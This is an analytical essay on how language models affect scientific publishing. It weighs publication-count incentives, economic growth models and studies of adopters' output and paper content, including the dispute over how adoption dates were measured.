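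The result depends on the original 100 papers keeping their value. If the extra writing distracted their authors and each of those papers lost 8 per cent of its value, the gain would disappear. The additional papers also take reviewers' and readers' time, and if each displaces more than 2 units of these people's own work, science is worse off.

With 40 per cent more papers, total value falls only if the average value per paper drops by more than 29 per cent. But that calculation requires a scale on which 10 is worth five times as much as 2, and reviewers' scores, acceptance rates and citation counts are not such scales. If the average reviewer's score fell by 29 per cent, the average paper would not necessarily contribute 29 per cent less to knowledge. To find out whether total value has risen, researchers would have to follow the work that people would have done anyway and assess the additional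 papers separately.

Real papers differ far more than the ones in the example. Ponterotto notes that even within a single journal, a small number of articles get a large share of the citations. Value is probably skewed as well, because a paper has to be correct, important and usable, and weakness in any of these can make the others worthless. Thousands of later studies may use a good new method, while most papers answer a question that few people ask.

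Suppose that 5 of the 100 papers are worth 150 units each and the other 95 share the remaining 250. One more 150-unit paper would contribute nearly twice as much as all 40 weak ones. If each additional paper had even a 1 in 100 chance of being worth 150 units, those chances would add 60 units on average, three-quarters of the 80 units in the original example. Most of that benefit would come from papers very unlike the typical new submission, so judging the surge by its typical paper could miss it. But the count could also rise by 40 per cent without adding any important results.

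### What rewards for volume do to the additional papers

Goodhart's law, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite in their criticism of publication counts, helps explain which papers appear when writing becomes easier.

Authors write up a result if the credit for the paper is worth more than the effort. Suppose employers give credit worth 20 hours of work for any paper, plus one hour for each unit of the finding's value. If writing a paper takes 25 hours, authors write up only findings worth more than 5 units. If a language model then cuts the writing to 12 hours, even a worthless finding is worth writing up, because the credit for any paper is worth at least 20 hours.

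The same change gives researchers a reason to split one finding into several papers. A finding worth 10 units earns 30 hours of credit as one paper, and 50 hours as two papers of 5 units each. The second paper therefore adds 20 hours of credit, which is not worth the effort when a paper takes 25 hours to write but is when it takes 12. Splitting becomes worthwhile even though researchers are no less honest or able than before and the rewards have not changed.

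If employers instead gave three hours of credit per unit of value and nothing for the paper itself, faster writing would have a milder effect. The value above which authors write up a finding would fall from about 8 units to 4. The average value of a paper would still fall, but every additional paper would contribute something, and splitting work into more papers would earn no extra credit. The value of the additional papers thus depends on what employers and funders reward as well as on the tool.

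Other measures distort behaviour in other ways. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations to its recent articles, and Ponterotto points out that editors can raise it by accepting fewer papers. Judging researchers by the journals they publish in would therefore discourage some kinds of padding, but it would lead to another kind of gaming.

### How cheaper writing could speed up science

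Writing takes time that researchers could spend on research. The researcher who spends a fifth of her time on writing and learns to do it twice as fast could keep publishing the same number of papers and put the saved time into the research behind them. Her research time would rise from 80 to 90 per cent of the total, so each paper would have 12.5 per cent more research time behind it. Her paper count would not change, although this is probably the best use she could make of the tool.

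Much of what scientists write never becomes a paper. Chemistry World's *Survey finds principal investigators’ time taken up by grant writing* reports that more than 13,000 leaders of US government research projects spent an average of 42 per cent of their project time on administration in 2012. *Impact of Declining Proposal Success Rates on Scientific Productivity* (2015) cites a survey in which the lead researcher spent an average of 116 hours on each grant proposal. In astronomy, writing a proposal displaced between 0.41 and 0.48 of a paper. If only one proposal in five succeeds, each grant displaces more than two papers.

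Language models could return some of those hours to research, but researchers compete for grants. If everyone writes proposals in half the time and submits twice as many, funders will still make the same number of awards, and nobody will gain any time. Time saved on other paperwork is more likely to last. In the survey behind *The high resource impact of reformatting requirements for scientific papers*, 65 per cent of authors had spent at least one to three days adapting a rejected paper to other journals' layout rules. That work contributes nothing to science, and doing more of it gives no author an advantage.

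Scientists who write in a second language have more to gain. Suppose two researchers each need 160 hours for the research behind a paper. One writes it up in her first language in 40 hours, and the other takes 80 hours in his second. If a language model lets both finish writing in 20 hours, her output rises by 11 per cent and his by 33 per cent, and they can now publish at the same rate. His additional papers contain as much research as his earlier ones. Reviewers may also have rejected some of his good work because they mistook awkward English for weak reasoning, and clearer prose would help them judge it fairly. So a large rise in output among authors who write in a second language would not by itself suggest that they were padding their publication lists.

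When papers take less work to write, researchers may also publish results they would otherwise have set aside, especially findings that a treatment or method does not work. Suppose that 20 laboratories test a useless drug, using the conventional standard under which 1 such test in 20 gives a positive result by chance. One laboratory finds an effect and publishes it. The other 19 find nothing and do not publish, so anyone who reads the literature will conclude that the drug works. If ten of those 19 publish too, readers will see one positive result and ten negative ones, and will probably conclude that the drug does not work.

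The number of papers on the drug has risen from 1 to 11, and the new ones score low on most measures of novelty or citations. Yet reliable knowledge has grown, because people now know that the drug does nothing and can stop working on it. This gain could also last longer than one from a backlog of old drafts, since laboratories produce new negative results every year. But it depends on laboratories running real experiments and reporting them accurately, which fluent writing does not guarantee.

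### Slow stages

The time-share bound assumes that a researcher can use an hour saved on writing at any other stage, which is often impossible. If a laboratory depends on a microscope with room for six studies a year, and already writes six papers a year, faster writing will not increase its output.

Blekhman lists many of the slow stages in medical research. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, mice of the right genetic type take many months to breed, and recruiting patients can take years. Ethics committees, lawyers and peer reviewers add further delays. Co-authors also slow the writing stage. Wilke (2015) estimates in *When will that paper be ready?* that each senior co-author adds at least a month to the process, and a faster first draft does not make a busy colleague read it sooner.

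A delay does not always reduce output, however. A scientist waiting for a co-author's comments can work on another paper, so the wait postpones each paper without reducing the total. A fully booked microscope, by contrast, limits how many papers scientists can produce. Delay still matters for progress, because other people cannot build on a result until they have it.

Blekhman also describes Capable, a start-up that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. To work that fast, the company built its own animal facility, got its procedures approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby.

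### Economic models of AI in the production of ideas

Economists have tried to work out what such limits mean for science as a whole. Agrawal and colleagues begin with a disagreement between two leading growth economists, Daron Acemoglu and Charles Jones. Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise US output by at most 0.90 per cent over ten years. He considered AI that takes over tasks in the ordinary economy, and left out the possibility that it would transform science because he thought this unlikely within a decade. Jones, also in 2024, considered what would happen if AI helped produce new ideas, and used growth of perhaps 10 per cent a year as a thought experiment. Much of the gap between their figures comes from whether AI is assumed to speed up research or only the production of goods and services.

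Agrawal and colleagues build a model that has room for both views. They take the measure of research productivity that Bloom and colleagues used, call it ω, and divide it into four parts:

ω = α × β × γ × δ.

Here α is productivity in finding questions, β in forming ideas that might answer them, γ in designing something to test, and δ in testing it. For a team looking for a drug, the question might be how to correct a faulty protein, the idea a class of molecules that might attach to it, the design a particular molecule, and the test a laboratory experiment.

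Writing is not one of the four stages, so in this model a tool that only drafts manuscripts does not change ω. It can still speed up progress by giving scientists more time for the four stages, which has the same effect as a small increase in the number of scientists. A tool that improves the stages can do much more. Because the four terms multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the flow of new ideas, but a very low value for one will keep the product low.

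Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, is less optimistic about improving a single stage. He treats research as a set of tasks, of which writing up results is one, and assumes that doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another. If tasks that account for a share s of the research budget become λ times as productive, his formula gives a rise in the rate of progress by a factor of

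(1 − s + s × λ^(−b))^(−1/b).

The number b lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the slower tasks hold back the rest. When b is 1, every project needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, and the formula becomes the time-share bound. Benjamin Jones cites estimates that put b at about 1/2 in a typical field. At that value, making a fifth of the work twice as productive adds 13 per cent, compared with 11 when b is 1. Making it infinitely productive adds 56 per cent, compared with 25, because researchers can partly make up for too little of one task with more of another. For a paper, that might mean longer explanations and fewer experiments, so the higher figure applies to progress only if writing can substitute for research.

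In this model, the number of tasks AI can perform matters much more than how well it performs a few of them. Benjamin Jones considers a case in which machines already account for a third of research spending and then become infinitely good at every task they handle. If AI takes over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, progress becomes at most 4 times as fast. If it takes over nine tenths, progress could become 225 times as fast.

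He finds support for strong bottlenecks in his field, economics. A computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists do not understand the economy millions of times better than they used to. Charles Jones (2026) gives the same example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* and explains that people still have to decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test.

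That essay is part of more recent work in which Charles Jones has moved closer to Acemoglu. Agrawal and colleagues report his estimate that automating all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50 per cent even if machines did it infinitely well. This is the time-share bound with s equal to one third. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the US economy, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), so by the same bound unlimited free software would make the country only roughly 2 per cent richer.

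These are one-off gains from machines getting better at a fixed set of tasks. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) also allows AI to produce new ideas, which lead to more automation and then to more ideas. If automation continues as it has in the US economy since 1950, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead comes to resemble the computer industry, where automation has been fastest, growth eventually explodes, and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. This happens only when machines have taken over the last tasks that need people.

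*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) objects that automation will come much sooner. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest case that Jones and Tonetti consider. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take bottlenecks. Agrawal and colleagues assume that human judgement will remain hard for AI to match across the full range of scientific tasks for about ten years. If AI acquires it sooner, their model will understate the effect.

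The answer may also differ between fields. Benjamin Jones expects very capable AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because nearly all the work is thinking, but to speed up drug development much less. Oettl (2026) explains in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* that software testing is also digital, so an AI system can go from question to test thousands of times without waiting for anything physical. In materials science, by contrast, Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to propose new substances faster than laboratories can make them.

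## Studies of researchers who adopt language models

Faster drafting could hardly raise a researcher's output by more than about 30 per cent, but the best-known estimates of the increase among researchers who adopt language models are higher. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) produced these estimates from 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. About 1.2 million were on arXiv, 676,000 on SSRN and 221,000 on bioRxiv. Kusumegi and colleagues excluded papers in the core subfields of AI so that growth in AI research would not look like a gain in productivity.

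To detect language-model use, the researchers counted how often each word appeared in abstracts from before 2023, asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite those abstracts, and counted the words again in the rewrites. Their detector estimates how closely a new abstract's wording resembles the rewrites and flags the abstract if the estimate exceeds a set threshold. They count an author as an adopter from the month of the author's first flagged abstract onward.

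Kusumegi and colleagues then followed 168,553 authors from January 2022. They compared the change in each adopter's monthly output with the change among similar authors who had not adopted language models. If adopters' output rose by 50 per cent and non-adopters' by 10 per cent, for example, the estimated gain would be 36 per cent (1.5/1.1 = 1.36).

| Adopters | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
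| All | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 37.7% or 43.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |

(The article's text and the caption to its chart give different arXiv figures for the last group.) The pattern is consistent with a tool that mainly saves writing time, because people spend longer writing in a second language. But Kusumegi and colleagues inferred native language from names and employers, which are only a rough guide.

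Filimonovic and colleagues, who identified adopters by marker words such as "delve", found gains of a similar size in published work. They used Scopus, a large publication database, to follow social scientists from 2021 to 2024, and matched each adopter with one or more non-adopters who had almost the same publication record, field and career stage in 2021. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025), the working paper behind their article, describes how they used these characteristics to estimate each researcher's probability of becoming an adopter, then matched adopters with non-adopters whose probability was nearly equal.

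Adopters published about 15 per cent more than matched non-adopters in 2023 and 36 per cent more in 2024. The gains were larger among early-career researchers and those outside English-speaking countries. They were also larger in economics and psychology than in sociology. Men and women gained about equally.

The 2023 figure is hard to attribute to drafting. ChatGPT appeared in late November 2022, and a social science paper often takes a year or more to get through peer review, so authors had probably finished many of the papers published in 2023 before they could use it. Journals also have limited space, so adopters could publish more than non-adopters without any rise in the total. Suppose a journal publishes 100 papers a year, half of them by people who later adopt language models. If adopters then take 58 of the places, they publish 38 per cent more than the others, although the journal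 still publishes 100 papers. Comparing adopters with non-adopters can't distinguish such a shift from a rise in the total. Preprint sites have no fixed number of places, so the estimates for arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN don't have this problem.

### A dispute over when adoption begins

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a flaw in how Kusumegi and colleagues date adoption. If an author posts nothing in some months and three or four papers in others, a detector that flags papers at random will probably flag the first one in a busy month, because more papers mean more chances of a flag. The month before cannot contain a flagged paper, so it is more likely to be a quiet one. Kusumegi and colleagues used that month as the baseline for later output, so output seems to rise even when the author only returns to the usual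 rate.

Renault and colleagues worked out the size of the error for authors who post papers at random around a steady average. If the detector flags a share p of papers, later output appears to be higher by a factor of

1 / (1 − p).

A detector that flags one paper in five would produce an apparent 25 per cent gain in output even if output had not changed. In 1,000 simulations, each with 100,000 authors whose average output stayed constant, a standard statistical test showed a rise in 99.8 per cent of cases when each author's first flagged paper set the adoption date, and in 4.9 per cent when dates were assigned at random.

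They then rebuilt the arXiv study from the original records and found an average rise of about 43 per cent. The rise was about 45 per cent when they replaced the detector with a rule that flagged any abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find", and 35 per cent when they assigned flags at random. When they applied the real detector to January 2020 through June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, they still found a rise of 12 per cent.

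Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accept that the error is real but argue that it is too small to explain their result. They point out that if language models did raise output, random flags would also tend to land in months when output surged and so pick up part of the true effect. This is a reasonable objection to the random and keyword tests. It does not apply to the test on years before ChatGPT, but the error is smaller in that test because the detector flagged fewer papers in those years.

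Their reply also gives new estimates, from comparisons that the dating error should not distort:

| Comparison | Estimated rise in output |
|---|---|
| Detector's flags against random flags at the same rate | 13% or 20%, depending on the detection threshold |
| Authors flagged in 2023: first half of 2024 against first half of 2022 | 17% or 25%, depending on the threshold |
| New adopters against a group that includes people who adopted later | 7% |

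Each comparison has a weakness. The second has no control group, so anything else that raised output between 2022 and 2024, such as recovery from the pandemic, would count as part of the gain. But Kusumegi and colleagues found no rise when they made the same comparison with data from before ChatGPT. The third probably understates the gain, because some of the control group began using language models during the period.

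In a further test, they flagged the same small share of papers in two ways, choosing either those that looked most like a language model's writing or those that looked least like it. The dating error should be equally large in both cases. When they flagged only 0.2 per cent of papers, the two estimates differed by 15.3 per cent, in the direction expected if language models raise output. The difference shrank as they flagged more papers, because the two groups then overlapped more.

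The two sides' figures are more compatible than their conclusions. When Renault and colleagues flagged papers at random, they found an apparent rise of 17 per cent with a tenth of papers flagged and 36 per cent with a fifth flagged. Kusumegi and colleagues' detector flags 14.7 per cent of papers at its lower threshold, about midway between those two shares. On that basis, the dating error could account for roughly two-thirds of the apparent gain on arXiv, and the remainder would be close to the 13 per cent in the table.

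A gain of 7 to 25 per cent is therefore more credible for arXiv than 36 per cent. Given the share of their time that researchers spend writing, faster writing could produce most or all of a gain that size, so these data no longer show that AI helped at other stages. Neither side gives separate corrected figures for bioRxiv or SSRN, where the original estimates were higher.

The estimated differences in gains between groups of authors may also be too large, since the dating error grows with the share of papers that the detector flags. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) estimates that after ChatGPT appeared, the share of AI-generated sentences in a paper rose by 6.6 percentage points for first authors outside English-speaking countries and by 4.6 points for first authors in English-speaking countries. If the detector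 flags the first group's papers more often, that group's apparent gain will be larger even if the true gains are the same.

The method used by Filimonovic and colleagues may have a related problem, although they do not measure output against the month before adoption. Suppose that every researcher publishes an average of four papers in 2023 and 2024, with ordinary random variation, and that one paper in ten contains a marker word by chance. People who happen to publish more have more chances to use such a word. The researchers with at least one marked paper would average 4.8 papers, and the others 3.6, a gap of 34 per cent. Matching researchers on their 2021 records would not remove this gap, because it arises from luck in later years.

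This invented case does not show that the gain Filimonovic and colleagues found is false. Their results were consistent when they used different matching ratios, word lists and definitions of an adopter. But those checks would address this problem only if the researchers identified adopters from one set of papers and counted a different set, or otherwise accounted for the number of papers each person had published.

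### Who adopts, and whom the detectors miss

None of these researchers assigned language models at random, so adopters may differ from non-adopters in ways that affect their output. Liang (2025) examined 1.1 million preprints and published papers and found more signs of language-model use in papers whose first authors post preprints frequently. Kusumegi and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing each author's output with that author's earlier output. This removes the effect of constant differences, such as belonging to a large laboratory, but not of changes that coincide with adoption, such as a new grant. They acknowledge this limitation and do not claim that adoption caused the gain.

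*AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest* reports that authors whose papers showed a larger increase in AI-generated text also increased their publication counts more. This offers some independent support for a link between AI use and output, because the comparison does not require an adoption date. It does not show whether the tools raised output or busier people relied on them more.

Detection is also incomplete. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers?*, examined Scopus papers whose authors acknowledged using ChatGPT and found that about 70 per cent contained none of 12 marker words in the title or abstract. Any study that relies on such words must therefore count some adopters as non-adopters. Filimonovic and colleagues infer that the true effect is probably larger than their estimate. That follows if the method misses adopters at random,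 since any gain among those it misses would also raise the comparison group's output, but not if the method mainly finds people who publish a lot.

Kusumegi and colleagues' detector compares whole distributions of words, but only in abstracts, and it is likely to miss authors who heavily edit the model's text. It also cannot identify which co-author used a language model, so a professor may count as an adopter because a student used one to polish a single abstract.

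The signs of language-model use also change over time. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, counted words associated with language-model use in 221,425 summaries of research projects funded by British and American agencies. Their frequency rose steeply from 2023. In 2026 it fell to well below its peak at the US National Science Foundation and UK Research and Innovation, but kept rising at the US National Institutes of Health. Naser cannot tell whether researchers funded by the first two used AI less, used newer models that favour different words, or learned to delete these words. In a study that used the same words to date adoption in 2026, new adopters would therefore be hard to distinguish from old ones.

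### Polished prose as a signal of quality

Kusumegi and colleagues also asked whether good writing still indicates good research. They measured the complexity of abstracts with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

A low score means long sentences and long words, so they reversed the sign so that higher numbers mean more complex writing. To measure quality, they checked which of the preprints posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

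More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of a language model, but with a lower chance among assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found both patterns on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, even after allowing for a paper's field and the month it appeared. They found the same reversal for other features of the prose, including promotional language.

Publication by June 2024 is a crude test, because a preprint from that spring had only a few months to get through review. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on all 7,243 papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference that publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. They used the scores from about 28,000 reviews instead of publication and found the same reversal.

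They conclude that language models have brought an influx of manuscripts that are "linguistically complex but substantively underwhelming". The reversal does not establish that adopters' research got worse, because complex prose could go from predicting publication to predicting failure even if nobody's research changed. Suppose that half of all researchers are careful, with a 60 per cent chance of publishing each paper, and half are careless, with a 30 per cent chance. Before language models, the careful ones write complex prose and the careless ones write plainly, so complex prose predicts success. Then everyone starts using a language model that writes ornate sentences. The careful researchers simplify them, and the careless ones submit them unchanged. Complex prose now predicts failure, although each researcher does the same work as before and the average chance of publication is still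 45 per cent.

The reversal therefore shows that editors can no longer treat complex writing as a sign of quality, and that among assisted papers it now suggests lower quality. It does not show whether adopters' work declined. Testing that would require comparing the same researchers' papers before and after adoption, using a measure of quality that does not depend on the writing. Kusumegi and colleagues made this before-and-after comparison for the number of papers but not for their quality.

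Their data also give reason to doubt their claim that complex language "often disguises weak scientific contributions". The ICLR reviewers gave lower scores to assisted papers with complex language, so the prose did not mislead them, at least on average. Some reviewers may also have recognised a language model's style and marked a paper down for that alone, so the scores may partly reflect dislike of the style. Either way, editors who once used the prose to decide which papers to read carefully can no longer do so.

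### Journals, citations and references

Filimonovic and colleagues judged quality by the impact factors of the journals where adopters published. These were 1.3 per cent higher than their matches' in 2023 and 2.0 per cent higher in 2024. The study used each journal's 2019 impact factor throughout so that changes in the journals' standing would not affect the comparison. The gain is tiny, equivalent to moving from an impact factor of 3 to 3.06, but it counts against a composition effect in which adopters' additional papers go to weaker journals.

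This is compatible with the ICLR result because Filimonovic and colleagues counted only papers that journals had accepted, while Kusumegi and colleagues included manuscripts whether or not they were accepted. If adopters wrote many more bad papers and editors rejected them all, published quality would hold steady while the quality of submissions fell. Filimonovic and colleagues also mention the concern that referees may not yet know all the ways AI can damage a paper, and errors that referees miss would not show up in an impact factor.

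McCreery and Naser's 2026 study of 1.17 million engineering papers, cited by Naser, also found that writing with a language model was associated with receiving more citations. Some of this association may reflect the popularity of a paper's subject rather than better research. Liang found more signs of language models in crowded research areas, where more readers might cite any given paper.

Some evidence suggests that AI has also changed what researchers read. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Kusumegi and colleagues used records of 246 million visits to arXiv to compare people who arrived from Bing with people who arrived from Google, before and after that date, a method that does not depend on detecting AI in anyone's prose. After the chatbot was added, Bing users opened books 26.3 per cent more often than the comparison with Google would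 predict, and they opened newer and less-cited works.

After adopting language models, researchers were 11.9 per cent more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer and had slightly fewer citations. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) also reports that assisted papers cite more references, on a wider range of topics, than unassisted papers from the same period.

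If people are finding relevant work they would otherwise have missed, AI is helping with the research and not just the drafting. But *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* warns that a longer and more varied reference list can contain works that have little to do with the argument. In CEP's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), Mathijs de Vaan, one of Kusumegi's co-authors, explains that the team counted only references it could confirm were real. A separate project covers invented references. The reading data therefore show that people searched more broadly, but not that they made better use of what they found.

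### The argument for accepting the tools

Filimonovic and colleagues argue from their results that universities and journals should accept language models and ask authors to disclose how they used them. They say that publishing has high fixed costs, which fall hardest on people without fluent English, experienced mentors or large grants. A language model costs little and is available almost anywhere. In their data, the people who faced the highest costs gained the most.

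They think a ban would do little to stop misconduct. People would keep using the tools in secret, and nobody could tell an author who had used them to correct some grammar from one who had generated a whole paper. Enforcement would rely on detectors that are easy to evade and often flag the writing of non-native speakers as AI-generated. They propose instead that each article include a short standard statement of what the authors used AI for, such as polishing the language, writing code or drafting.

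Their own study detects AI use from word choice, but they can still reasonably object to detectors, because an error rate that is tolerable in an average over thousands of researchers is too high when a journal accuses one of them. Their argument about fairness also holds even if the true gain in output is much smaller than 36 per cent, because a fairer reading of work by non-native speakers would be worthwhile even if the number of papers did not rise. Their broader hope that research as a whole will become faster has weaker support, because the evidence consists of publication counts and journal rankings.

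### AI as a research method

Much larger figures for AI and scientific output come from research on a different use of AI, as a research method. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, January 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, papers that used AI in this way. It found 310,957, or 0.75 per cent of the total, and its classifications agreed well with those of expert readers.

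Hao and colleagues count researchers as users of AI if they used it in the research itself, not if they used it only to write the paper. A geologist who trains a neural network to find faults in seismic data would count, but a chemist who uses ChatGPT only to draft his papers would not. Most of the methods they found are much older than ChatGPT, and one of the most common, principal component analysis, is a statistical technique from 1901. Their results concern the analysis stage of research more than the writing stage, so they can't be used to estimate how language models affect researchers' writing.

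Researchers who used AI in this sense published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. (The article's wording is "3.02 times more", which could mean 4.02 times as many, but the University of Chicago, where one of its authors works, gives "3.02 times as many".) AI papers received about twice as many citations a year as other papers. Junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 for those who did not.

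A threefold gap in output is far too large to attribute to AI. Researchers who publish more are more likely to have at least one paper written with AI, whether or not AI raises their output. In a group where 90 researchers publish one paper a year each and 10 publish ten each, the 10 prolific researchers write more than half of the 190 papers. If a few of those papers, chosen at random, used AI, the prolific researchers would probably have written more than half of those too. On average, the researchers behind a paper that used AI would publish about three times as many papers as the group as a whole, even though AI had no effect on anyone's output.

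Hao and colleagues report that the advantage persists when they compare scientists with similar early careers, which they take as a sign that AI contributes to it. The comparison helps, but scientists whose careers start alike can diverge later for many reasons, and the more prolific ones will again have more chances to publish an AI paper. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

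They also found that AI papers cover less ground. They converted each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, in which papers on similar subjects lie close together. For a sample of papers with points p₁ to pₙ and centre c, they defined the breadth of the sample as the distance from the centre to the farthest paper:

breadth = max ‖pᵢ − c‖.

The median breadth was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for other papers, and AI papers were narrower in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22 per cent less often. Hao and colleagues think the main reason is that AI works best where data are plentiful, which draws researchers towards established problems and away from new questions with little data.

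The paper describes the 4.63 per cent as a reduction in the range of topics that scientists study, but the figure only compares samples of AI papers with samples of other papers. AI papers make up 0.75 per cent of the total, so their narrowness can have done little so far to narrow science as a whole, and they could even widen a field if they covered topics that nobody else had. The finding matters more for the future, because if most researchers adopted AI methods and kept to the same well-documented problems, the number of papers could grow quickly while the range of questions shrank.

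### Older models and the recent surge

These results mostly describe older AI. Kusumegi and colleagues' data end in June 2024, before reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and software agents that can search the literature and write a report on their own. Kusumegi and colleagues expect later effects to be much larger than those they measured. Filimonovic and colleagues' data also end in 2024. Hao and colleagues include papers up to 2025 but regard their analysis of the newest tools as preliminary.

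Most of arXiv's recent surge came after that. If every author on arXiv had adopted a language model after September 2024 and then posted 36.2 per cent more papers, as in Kusumegi and colleagues' original estimate, total submissions would also have risen by 36.2 per cent. In September 2026, submissions were 63 per cent above their earlier trend. With a gain of 20 per cent per author, adoption would explain about a third of that excess, and less if some authors had adopted earlier or never did. The rest must come from something these studies did not measure, such as more powerful tools, new authors, or less research in each paper.

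## Studies of what the papers contain

If authors are putting less research into each paper, the papers should look different. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for such differences in the full texts of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The computer science, mathematics and physics papers came from arXiv, and the health and life sciences papers came from PubMed Central, the US National Institutes of Health's free archive of biomedical articles.

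### A search for a break in 2022

Bekkerman and colleagues calculated a yearly average for each feature of the papers, such as the number of references, and fitted a line that could bend in 2022:

y = a + β₁ × (year − 2015) + β₂ × max(0, year − 2022).

Here β₁ is a feature's yearly change up to 2022, and β₂ is how much that yearly change differs afterwards. If the feature continues its earlier trend, β₂ is zero.

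Some words clearly broke from their trends. Of 14,484 common English words, 796 became more frequent after 2022, 199 became less frequent, and 71 rose and then fell. "Underscore" and "establish" became more common, "good" and "happen" became less common, and "delve" peaked in 2024 before dropping sharply. Vocabulary changed most in computer science and hardly at all in mathematics. But 20 of the words that gained most together make up only about 1 in 400 words of an arXiv paper's main text, up from 1 in 900 in 2015.

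Most broader features of the papers continued their earlier trends. The variety of words within a passage showed no break in trend in any of the five disciplines. Technical terms made up a growing share of each paper's vocabulary throughout the period, though the growth slowed slightly in physics. The share of computer science papers with the same five core sections in the same order rose from 25 to 55 per cent over the decade, without a visible jump after 2022.

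The largest changes were in the number of papers and, in biomedicine, in how much each one contains.

| Feature | Yearly change up to 2022 | Yearly change after 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science papers | +4,300 | +13,100 |
| Physics papers | +830 | +3,100 |
| Health science papers | +8,800 | +8,000 |
| Life science papers | +2,700 | +5,500 |
| References per health science paper | +0.9 | +2.6 |
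| Figures per life science paper | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Figures per physics paper | +0.13 | −0.03 |

(The first four rows add together the trends that Bekkerman and colleagues report for each region of the world.)

The tripling in computer science overstates the acceleration, because a straight line is a poor fit for a field that grows by a percentage each year. If a field grew by a steady 18 per cent a year, its yearly increase in papers would be more than twice as large in the later period as in the earlier one. The acceleration is clearer in physics, where output had been almost flat and the yearly increase rose from under 2 per cent of an average year's papers to about 6 per cent. Growth in mathematics also steepened, from about 170 additional papers a year to 1,200, though only the rise in Asia was statistically clear. AI-written prose is unlikely to explain the faster growth in mathematics,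 because mathematicians' vocabulary barely changed. In the health and life sciences, the pandemic disrupted research in 2022, which exaggerates the rise the following year.

These figures mostly do not fit arXiv's complaint about thin papers. If authors everywhere were splitting their work into smaller papers, papers should have become shorter, with fewer figures and tables. In biomedicine, figures and tables per paper grew faster after 2022, and computer science papers kept getting longer. Only physics fits the complaint, and only loosely, since its papers stopped growing but hardly shrank. However, a longer paper with more figures does not necessarily have more substance, because a language model can lengthen a discussion and a coding tool can draw additional charts from the same data.

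### A false decline in biomedical variety

A related worry is that researchers who rely on the same tools will drift towards the same subjects, as Hao and colleagues suggested of AI methods. To measure how varied a field is, Bekkerman and colleagues described each paper by the share of its vocabulary that each term accounts for. They then calculated the distance between pairs of papers. If P and Q are the shares for two papers and M is the average of the two, the distance is

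D = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)).

The distance between two papers is 0 if they use the same terms in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no terms in common. A field's topic diversity is the average distance over many random pairs, which is usually close to 1 because two random papers share few terms.

Topic diversity was flat in mathematics and physics. In computer science, it began falling well before 2022, as researchers converged on deep learning, and the decline slowed slightly after that year. In the health and life sciences, it fell faster after 2022, as language models spread, which looked like evidence that these models were narrowing research.

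Most of that fall came from boilerplate. Biomedical journals have increasingly standardised their statements about licences, data availability, conflicts of interest and each author's contribution. Suppose two papers have no research terms in common, but identical boilerplate makes up a share b of each. The distance between them is then

D = √(1 − b).

If b is 3 per cent, the distance drops from 1 to about 0.985, even though the research differs as much as before. That drop is about the size of the entire decline measured in computer science over the decade. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 boilerplate phrases, most of the biomedical decline disappeared, and neither field showed a statistically significant break in 2022.

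The correction may hide some real convergence, because the removed phrases include "study design" and "statistical analysis", which researchers also use to describe their work. A further test in the health sciences still favoured a faster decline by about 7 to 1, but that evidence disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues left out 2025.

### What steady averages can miss

Bekkerman and colleagues' results count against the idea that papers in general became vaguer, less technical or more alike. They also give no sign that the literature was transformed for the better, since a shift to new questions and new kinds of paper should have changed the same trends. Both conclusions depend on how well the measures capture these qualities.

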